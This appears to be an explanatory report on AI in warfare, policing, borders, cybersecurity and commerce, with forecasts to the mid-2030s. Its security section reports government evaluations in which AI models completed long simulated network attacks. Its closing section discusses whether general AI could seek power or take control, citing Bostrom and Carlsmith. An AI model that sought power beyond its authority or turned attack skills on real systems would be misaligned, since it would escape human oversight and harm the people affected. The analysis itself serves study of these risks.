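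These are the company's own figures, but they are better evidence than most manufacturers offer. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. The cars drive only on mapped urban roads, so the results provide little evidence of how they would perform on a snowy country lane. The results also don't establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate even 270 million miles would produce only about three.

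Liability has already closed down one robotaxi company, whereas no army has lost its right to fly drones after one accident. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because regulators said the company had withheld footage, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business the following year.

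### How live facial recognition works

To use live facial recognition, police first compile a watchlist of photographs. The watchlist for a police trial in Western Australia from 22 June to 31 October 2026 covered about 4,000 people, including suspects, people with outstanding warrants and missing persons, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Software converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. A camera on or near a marked van then films passers-by, and the software converts their faces in the same way and compares each one with every face on the watchlist. If two sets of numbers are similar enough, the software sends an alert. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Under the Western Australian force's rules, a match alone cannot justify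 an arrest.

In a live facial recognition trial in Western Australia, software scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them false, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*. Police made 122 arrests. They quote an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. The share of alerts that were false, about 3%, is more useful to an officer who receives an alert.

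The difference matters more when few wanted people pass the camera. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false.

| Trial | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
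|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3% |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | About 1 in 500,000 | 100% |

The British trial had the lower error rate per face, but its only alert was wrong. The trial cost more than £320,000, and no arrests resulted from alerts. Both forces used software from the Japanese company NEC, so the number of wanted people in the crowd probably explains much of the difference in how often alerts were correct, though one alert is too few to be sure. A good target detector becomes unreliable for the same reason when it searches a wide area with few targets.

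A less accurate system would be unusable. The European Commission warns that even a 0.1% error rate can have serious effects in places such as train stations. At that rate, the Australian trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones, so 83% of the alerts would have been wrong. A longer watchlist also causes more errors, because the software compares every face with every entry. With 40,000 names instead of 4,000, the same crowd might have produced about 90 false alerts instead of nine.

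Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argues that the real error rate will be known only when courts have tried the 122 people arrested, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). But an acquittal wouldn't show that the camera had confused one person with another. More importantly, the published results omit how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. Police could estimate this number by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the camera.

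Errors may also fall unevenly across ethnic groups. In a 2025 report by London's Metropolitan Police, eight of ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends partly on the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If 40% of them had been black, chance alone would have produced eight or more false alerts for black people out of ten only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, so the force would need to publish both for others to check its claim.

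Even an accurate system may be disproportionate. The number of faces scanned in Western Australia equals about 45% of the state's population, although some people must have passed the cameras more than once. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre asked whether scanning more than a million people was proportionate in a democratic society. The police reply that they immediately delete the images of anyone not on the list. This limits what they can learn about those people but doesn't answer her question, because the system still checks the identity of everyone who walks past the cameras.

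Police are expanding their use of live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests, and the force now plans fixed cameras in London's West End. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, fixed cameras led to 173 arrests and recorded crime fell by 10.5%, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Without a comparison with similar districts, it is impossible to tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

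Human checks appear weaker when police search old footage or photographs than when they use live facial recognition from a van, where an officer can ask the person's name before doing anything else. British police make more than 300,000 searches of old images a year. Inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. About a third of officers wrongly thought that a match legally counts as evidence of identification, or were unsure whether it does.

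### Robots that police control

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas. After negotiations failed, police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. This was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The robot was not autonomous, since officers chose the target, steered the robot and detonated the charge.

San Francisco's proposed "killer robots" were also remotely controlled. In November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases if a senior officer approved. The board reversed its decision a week later, after protests.

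Killing by remote control can be harder for police to justify, because the officer operating the weapon is in no danger. She can't claim self-defence and may have time to wait. But police may also give up on negotiation sooner if killing carries no risk for them.

Some police robots move by themselves. New York's police tested a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and 2024. It carried cameras but no weapon, and officers accompanied it.

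### Why police may kill less readily than soldiers

The law of war generally lets armed forces attack enemy combatants because of who they are, even when they are asleep. Police are bound by human rights law, which requires them to consider what a person is doing at that moment, so they may not kill a sleeping murderer. Under UN principles adopted in 1990, police may intentionally kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

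The stricter rule makes sense because police can usually arrest a suspect, who keeps the right to life and to a trial. Police must also count harm to the suspect when judging whether force is proportionate, whereas soldiers, under the military rule, count only harm to civilians and their property.

Autonomous weapons are poorly suited to policing because no description set in advance can identify a person whom police may kill on sight. The software would have to determine whether someone was about to kill and whether a warning, a retreat or a less harmful weapon would be enough. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers armed conflict, so even a strong agreement under it would probably leave police weapons to national law and human rights courts.

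### Towers and guns at borders

The US uses "autonomous surveillance towers" to monitor its border with Mexico for people crossing on foot. A tower's radar detects movement, its camera turns towards it, and software labels the object as a person, an animal or a vehicle. If the software identifies a person, the system alerts border agents, who decide what to do. The towers are autonomous in that nobody has to watch the screens all day. They carry no weapons, and a false alarm usually wastes a patrol's time. Critics object that surveillance pushes migrants onto more dangerous desert routes, which better recognition software would not change.

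In 2006, a Samsung company presented the SGR-A1, a sentry system with cameras and a machine gun, for South Korea's border with North Korea. Published accounts disagree about whether it can fire without human approval, though the manufacturer has said that a person decides whether to fire. If that is correct, the SGR-A1 is not an autonomous weapon in its normal use.

The Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea is an unusually easy place to use an autonomous sentry gun, because it is fenced and almost nobody is allowed in. Even there, not everyone who crosses is an attacker. A gun that fired at anyone approaching from the north would have killed the North Korean soldier who got through the fences in October 2012 and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect.

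### AI in computer security

AI is better suited to computer attacks than to almost any physical task, because an attacker can try again after a failure and rarely has to answer for the damage. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

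OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the progress is not limited to one company. In February, the institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both models then exceeded that trend, though it is unclear whether this marks the start of a faster one.

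The simulations were easier to attack than a well-defended network because, according to the AI Security Institute, they had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article about trying such models in real cyber defence, warns that artificial tests give a limited picture of real-world use. The results therefore show that these models can link many steps of an attack together, but not that they could break into a bank whose staff are monitoring its network.

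Defenders still have to plan for less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They can use the same models to search their own software first, but they must also repair the flaws they find. A faulty repair may shut down a hospital's systems, while an attacker loses little from a failed attempt. Organisations that monitor their networks closely have an advantage that the tests did not include. Small organisations with old software and no security staff are the most exposed. Restricting access to the best models protects them only for a while, since the institute found that freely downloadable models had narrowed their lag behind the best models, which was six to ten months in 2025.

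### What the EU AI Act bans, allows and leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed general law on these civilian uses. It bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans the indiscriminate collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, this last ban applies only when the identification is live, remote, in a public space and for law enforcement. It therefore doesn't cover a shop that scans its customers, although data-protection law still applies.

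Article 5 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets member states allow police to use live recognition for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based only on the system's output.

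Much of the Australian trial would probably be illegal under these rules. During a press conference in its first week, the van picked out a woman who had failed to appear in court. Failing to appear would not by itself put her in any of the three groups.

The Act allows many other police and border uses but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Police need authorisation to search old footage for a suspect. The Act does not regulate comparing a traveller's face with their passport photograph. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties for police and migration systems to December 2027. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Statewatch's *Cop out* criticises such exemptions and lists uses proposed in studies for EU institutions, including AI that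 assigns asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch knew of no authority using AI this way.

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* explains that EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law governs war. The Act therefore does not apply to an autonomous weapon that a European army buys, but it would apply if police later used the weapon's recognition software to watch a demonstration.

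Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A government that wants to avoid the Act's rules on border drones therefore has a reason to classify their patrols as national security. Courts may have to decide when that classification is valid.

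## What experts expect over the next ten years

Expectations about AI in the mid-2030s come from surveys, published forecasts, and institutions' plans and budgets. Surveys show what a group of people believes. A forecast that gives a date and defines its terms is more useful, because events can prove it wrong. A budget request shows what an institution wants to buy, but officials also write requests to persuade, and legislators can refuse them.

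Forecasts of general AI, military purchases and software's skill as a pilot can't replace one another. For example, we can't infer what armies will buy in 2035 from a researcher's expectation of general AI in 2042, or when software will match a good pilot from an army's order for 300,000 drones.

### When researchers expect general AI

The research group AI Impacts has conducted the longest-running survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the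 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

Only about one in ten of the researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in these venues. The answers are also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict more accurately, collected newer answers from a smaller group. Its panel began with 339 computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also includes "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate geopolitical predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

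The institute defines general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

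The words "if it does" matter. Assuming that general AI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

Two other groups gave much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, invites volunteers to record predictions about the coming year. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers in the 2025 round gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, using a looser definition of general AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai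 mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031.

| Who answered | When | What must exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
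| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project: volunteers | For the 2025 round | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Cybernews: AI researchers | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |

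### Why the medians are decades apart

Much of the spread in forecasts for general AI comes from small words in its definition, such as "every". As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 kinds of intellectual task, and AI masters 95 of them by 2032 but needs until 2060 for the other five. Two experts could agree on all of this and still give different dates for general AI. One who defines it as doing "a wide range" of tasks would say 2032 or earlier, while one who requires every task would say 2060.

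Definitions can't fully explain the difference in dates, though. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, while the Forecasting Research Institute excluded physical work. The AI Impacts standard sounds harder to meet, but its respondents gave the earlier date. However, the institute added conditions about sales and about what its panel must agree on, and the two groups of respondents were different people.

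Respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the date when machines could do every task at 2042 and the date when they could do every occupation at 2098. The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Portfolio says that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers, the organisers randomly assigned people to a question about tasks or one about occupations. The dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Because assignment was random, it is unlikely that the gap arose from more cautious people getting the occupations question. The organisers also told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps people who think of a surgeon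 or a teacher imagine patients, parents and licensing boards anyway, while "tasks" makes them think of benchmarks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of framing effect as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with selection effects that may favour optimists about the field. The median from such a survey is reasonable evidence that researchers take seriously the possibility of general AI within their lifetimes, but poor evidence that it will arrive in any particular decade.

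### Extrapolating from recent progress

Other forecasters start from measurements. METR, an American non-profit, measures software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability.

If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a longer task is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target length / current length). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for computer-security tasks. At that rate, models would reach tasks of eight hours in November 2026 and tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, in August 2028. If doubling took seven months, the dates would be February 2027 and September 2029.

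The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected much slower progress. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The trend may slow as they expect, but the experts' date implies that it will slow almost immediately.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a date similar to that of the faster calculation, saying that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project tracks a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project moved its forecasts slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

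Progress on METR's benchmark tasks is easier to extrapolate than progress on real projects, because the tasks have a clear finish, whereas much of the work in a month-long project is deciding what is worth doing. Progress can also be uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The report says experts expect improvement across many specialised fields by 2028–2030 but disagree about how much and when.

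None of these dates is a forecast of when an autonomous weapon will work, and a model that can complete a month's worth of software engineering may be too large to run on a drone.

### What officers, researchers and drone makers expect

Predictions about weapons are usually less precise than those about general AI, and many come from people with a product or a policy to promote. The nearest dates come from Ukraine, whose former top commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, said the country must win the race for full autonomy no later than 2027, according to Euromaidan Press. This is more a deadline than a forecast, because he was saying what Ukraine needs.

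Walrus, who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, expected wider use of autonomous targeting within 18 months. The article quoting him also mentions the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so the 18 months probably end in late 2027 or in 2028. His colleague "Jack" was more cautious and said that systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision are still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. Both men build drones, but they work for the force that would have to depend on them, so they have a reason to be honest about failures.

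Merlin Hipp, whose company Lancelot Systems sells drone software, predicted that its next version would be as good as the very best drone pilots. The Ukrainian officer whose trials found that detection software kept missing targets also thought improvement was "just a matter of time", but gave no date. Brian Streem was more cautious, even though his company, Vermeer, sells navigation software for drones. He said that matching terrain to stored images is one piece among 35 others that have to work well.

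Bondar and Mande expect targeting software to act without an operator "soon" and people to move "eventually" from remote control to supervision, but they don't commit to a year for either change. They do not sell drones, but they want Washington to put more effort into autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov didn't commit to a date either when he was Ukraine's deputy prime minister. He told *The Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy," according to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*. The same article cites the arms-control scholar Matthijs Maas, who warns against treating full autonomy as inevitable.

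Some defence forecasts cover a longer period. A 2024 report on a US Department of Defense website has a section headed "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Use Certain". By the functional definition, such weapons had already been in use for decades, so whether the heading predicts anything new depends on which weapons it covers. In 2022, researchers in Hamburg asked 30 experts how twelve military technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040, for *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*. Their answers are now dated because they came before most of the drone war in Ukraine.

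Defence planners can repeat other people's guesses. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024) took its dates for general AI from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, including 2032 for a version with physical abilities. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded the Project and also has a drone company that works with Ukraine.

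For *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed nearly 450 geostrategists and foresight practitioners in November and December 2025. The scenarios they raised for 2036 included AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities and a war over Taiwan. The war could affect autonomous weapons more than the advance in AI. Ukraine and Russia developed drones quickly because they were fighting, and a war across a wide strait with heavy jamming would give both sides strong reasons to let weapons choose targets.

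### What AI researchers think of weapons work

The best-known survey of AI researchers' views on military work dates from 2019. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found that most opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. The researchers objected far less to other military work, especially logistics. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University published a survey of 160 American AI professionals, most of whom felt positive or neutral about working with the Defense Department.

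These results are compatible, because working for a defence ministry doesn't necessarily mean building a weapon that chooses whom to kill. But both surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are weak evidence of current opinion. The OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic in court in 2026 show that some staff still object, but because they chose to sign, we can't tell from them how common that view is.

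### Forecasts about work, taxis and security

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has forecast ordinary uses of AI in 2030. It expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by then, up from 4.1%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. It also expects 20% of American ride-hailing trips to be driverless, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity, up from 1%. The public's median forecast for working hours was 10%, Portfolio notes.

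The forecast about working hours will be the hardest to settle, because AI-assisted time is much harder to count than driverless trips. If an office worker asks a chatbot one question and then writes for an hour, statisticians could count one assisted minute or 60.

People in the industry expect far more change than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, their employer. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. Among staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults.

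Anthropic's employees may know something the public does not. They use the newest models, and many of them write software, which AI already does well. They also benefit if investors believe such predictions, and someone whose own job changes quickly may overestimate how quickly a nurse's or an electrician's job will change. Their answers about their own jobs are therefore better evidence about Anthropic than about the economy.

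The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers answers from May and June 2026, was more pessimistic about security. Both experts and superforecasters considered a major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050. In AI Impacts' survey, around 70% of researchers said that authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations was a cause for substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Those answers express concern rather than predict an outcome by a particular date, so they can't be proved wrong.

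The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, including those used by police and border agencies, until December 2027. That date is firmer than any in these surveys. If lawmakers postpone the duties again while facial-recognition cameras spread, surveillance will have grown faster than the rules that govern it.

### A request for $54 billion

The United States has the largest plan for autonomous weapons. Late in 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested roughly $54 billion for the group, according to CSIS, about 240 times the original budget.

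ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion request, which suggests that the money is not all for lethal autonomous weapons, despite the group's name.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
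| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and staff | 4.3 | 8% |

Some of the unmanned systems may choose their own targets, but many will probably have pilots. Only 8% of the $53.6 billion is specifically for collaborative autonomy. ExecutiveGov assigns the total to the Drone Dominance programme and treats Hegseth's one-time $50 billion request as separate, while MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the total inside the administration's one-time request. MeriTalk's account seems more likely, since ExecutiveGov's would mean there were two nearly equal requests.

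The administration wanted Congress to provide that money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that steady progress could not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's bill would give the group an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget.

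By early December, Congress looked unlikely to appropriate the $54 billion in the form requested. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* appeared alongside a headline saying that reconciliation seemed to have hit a dead end. But even the Senate committee's $3 billion, about an eighteenth of the request, would be 13 times what the group started with, so the money is better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed.

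### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In April Hegseth had told Congress to expect only a "sub-unified" command, which sits under an existing one.

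The Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo that Vincent obtained sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it. The Senate would have to confirm that officer.

Accounts differ on whether Congress must also approve the command itself. Vincent says a new unified combatant command requires a law. National Law Review says the president can create one under existing authority and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Defense Daily calls support for the command in the annual defense bill tenuous. The memo says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

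A command with a commander, a headquarters and borrowed powers therefore seems likely by October 2027 or soon after, but it seems much less likely to control a large budget of its own by then.

Army guidance from October 2026 also calls for faster fielding by fiscal 2028 of autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons), combat vehicles, supply boats, breaching systems and reconnaissance systems. Outsiders will be able to check whether soldiers have received these machines, but may not learn how much the machines do on their own. For example, a gun that automatically loads and aims at a target an officer has chosen could be described as "autonomous fires" in a press release but classed as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

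The Drone Dominance programme has the clearest target, about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Drone developers told Euromaidan Press that expensive computer boards make little sense in drones that armies expect to lose. The price may therefore limit how autonomous most of these drones can be.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter said that deploying such weapons would be practically feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria.

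The letter was right about feasibility. A weapon with an autonomous mode reached Libya five years later, and if Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Chasiv Yar is true, quadcopters much like the letter's example killed people within nine years. The letter also warned that these weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, cheap and available to everyone. Eleven years on, remotely piloted drones have come close to that, but drones that choose their own targets have not.

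The Pentagon's record on delivery is worse. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. By the August 2025 deadline, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then replaced the programme. Simple drones are easier to buy than the boats and loitering munitions in Replicator, so the plan to buy 340,000 of them in two years could still succeed, but it may well take longer.

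Forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the subject gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions on AI and other risks that had resolved by mid-2025.

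In 2026, AI again improved faster than experts expected. When the institute's latest survey opened in April, METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Some groups underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project's volunteers were about right for 2025. They underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Companies have also overestimated how soon AI would shrink their own workforces. In McKinsey's surveys, the share that expected this within a year was more than double the share that later reported it.

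These cases are few, and other people might choose different ones, but they suggest that software will gain capabilities somewhat earlier than forecast and that institutions will put systems into service somewhat later than officials promise. Few of the sources give a date in the mid-2030s, so the expectations below are partly interpolated from their nearer and later dates.

| Use | What exists at the end of 2026 | What most sources expect by the mid-2030s | Where they disagree | What would show them wrong |
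|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Routine terminal guidance and targeting software, long-established automatic defences, and combat trials of drones that choose targets on land | Many more drones, with autonomous targeting common where jamming is heavy, and people supervising more machines each | Whether software will be reliable enough to attack infantry, and how soon | Armies in 2035 still have a person choose nearly every land target, even under heavy jamming |
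| Policing and borders | Live facial recognition, unarmed surveillance towers and remotely operated robots | More cameras and automatic alerts, with people still deciding on arrests and force | How far courts and lawmakers will restrict surveillance | Cities remove fixed recognition cameras, or police adopt weapons that choose targets |
| Computer security | Models that complete long simulated attacks on networks without active defenders | Much more automated attack and defence | Whether attackers or defenders gain more | The length of task that models can complete stops growing for several years |
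| Commercial | About a fifth of American businesses use AI, and driverless taxis operate in several cities | AI in most office work and many more driverless trips | Whether AI mainly assists workers or replaces them | In 2030, AI assists with far less than 18% of American working hours, or driverless cars make far fewer than 20% of ride-hailing trips |

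## Why general AI would not by itself put machines in charge

A machine could do most intellectual work as well as skilled people and still govern nobody. None of the forecasts for general AI is a forecast of machines governing people, though many readers assume that general AI would lead to this. Whether machine rule is unlikely is a separate and much harder question, because people could give up control without needing to.

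### Ability, aims, means, authority and power

Suppose a finance ministry buys a general AI to work on the national budget. The AI could have any of the first four items in this table without having the one after it.

| What the AI has | What that means at the ministry | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It drafts a better budget than the staff do | Aims, if it answers each question and then stops |
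| Aims | It works towards a smaller deficit over many steps | Means, if it can read the accounts but not move money |
| Means of acting | It can send payments and instructions | Authority, if the law still requires a minister's approval |
| Legal authority | A law lets it set spending limits | Power, if departments ignore the limits or parliament repeals the law |
| Actual power | Its decisions take effect and nobody can reverse them | |

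A machine would not have to acquire means, power and authority in that order. A program that stole a ministry's passwords would have means without authority, and a general who seizes parliament has power without any legal right to it. Authority can also remain after the power to use it has gone. British monarchs can still legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708. People who worry about AI mostly fear that it will gain power without authority, so a constitution that reserved every office for humans would not reassure them.

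In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would keep corruption out of government tenders. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so the authority stayed with him. Diella could still gain real influence if officials accepted every recommendation it made, as some users of targeting software do. To measure that influence, an outsider would need to know how often officials overruled Diella.

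### Intelligence without a wish to rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Both sides now use this argument, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island.

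If Bostrom's thesis is right, intelligence alone does not give a machine the goal of governing. He presents the thesis as a warning because intelligence does not make a machine benevolent either. He limits it to what is logically possible, and notes that engineers might find it hard to give a very intelligent system the goal they intended. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Neither argument lets us predict which goals companies' systems will have.

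Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start winning just because engineers made it more intelligent.

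In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun trace the fear of domineering machines to human evolution. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others and reproduce, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems have not gone through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent yet live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The two writers do expect people to turn AI into weapons, and count that among the real risks.

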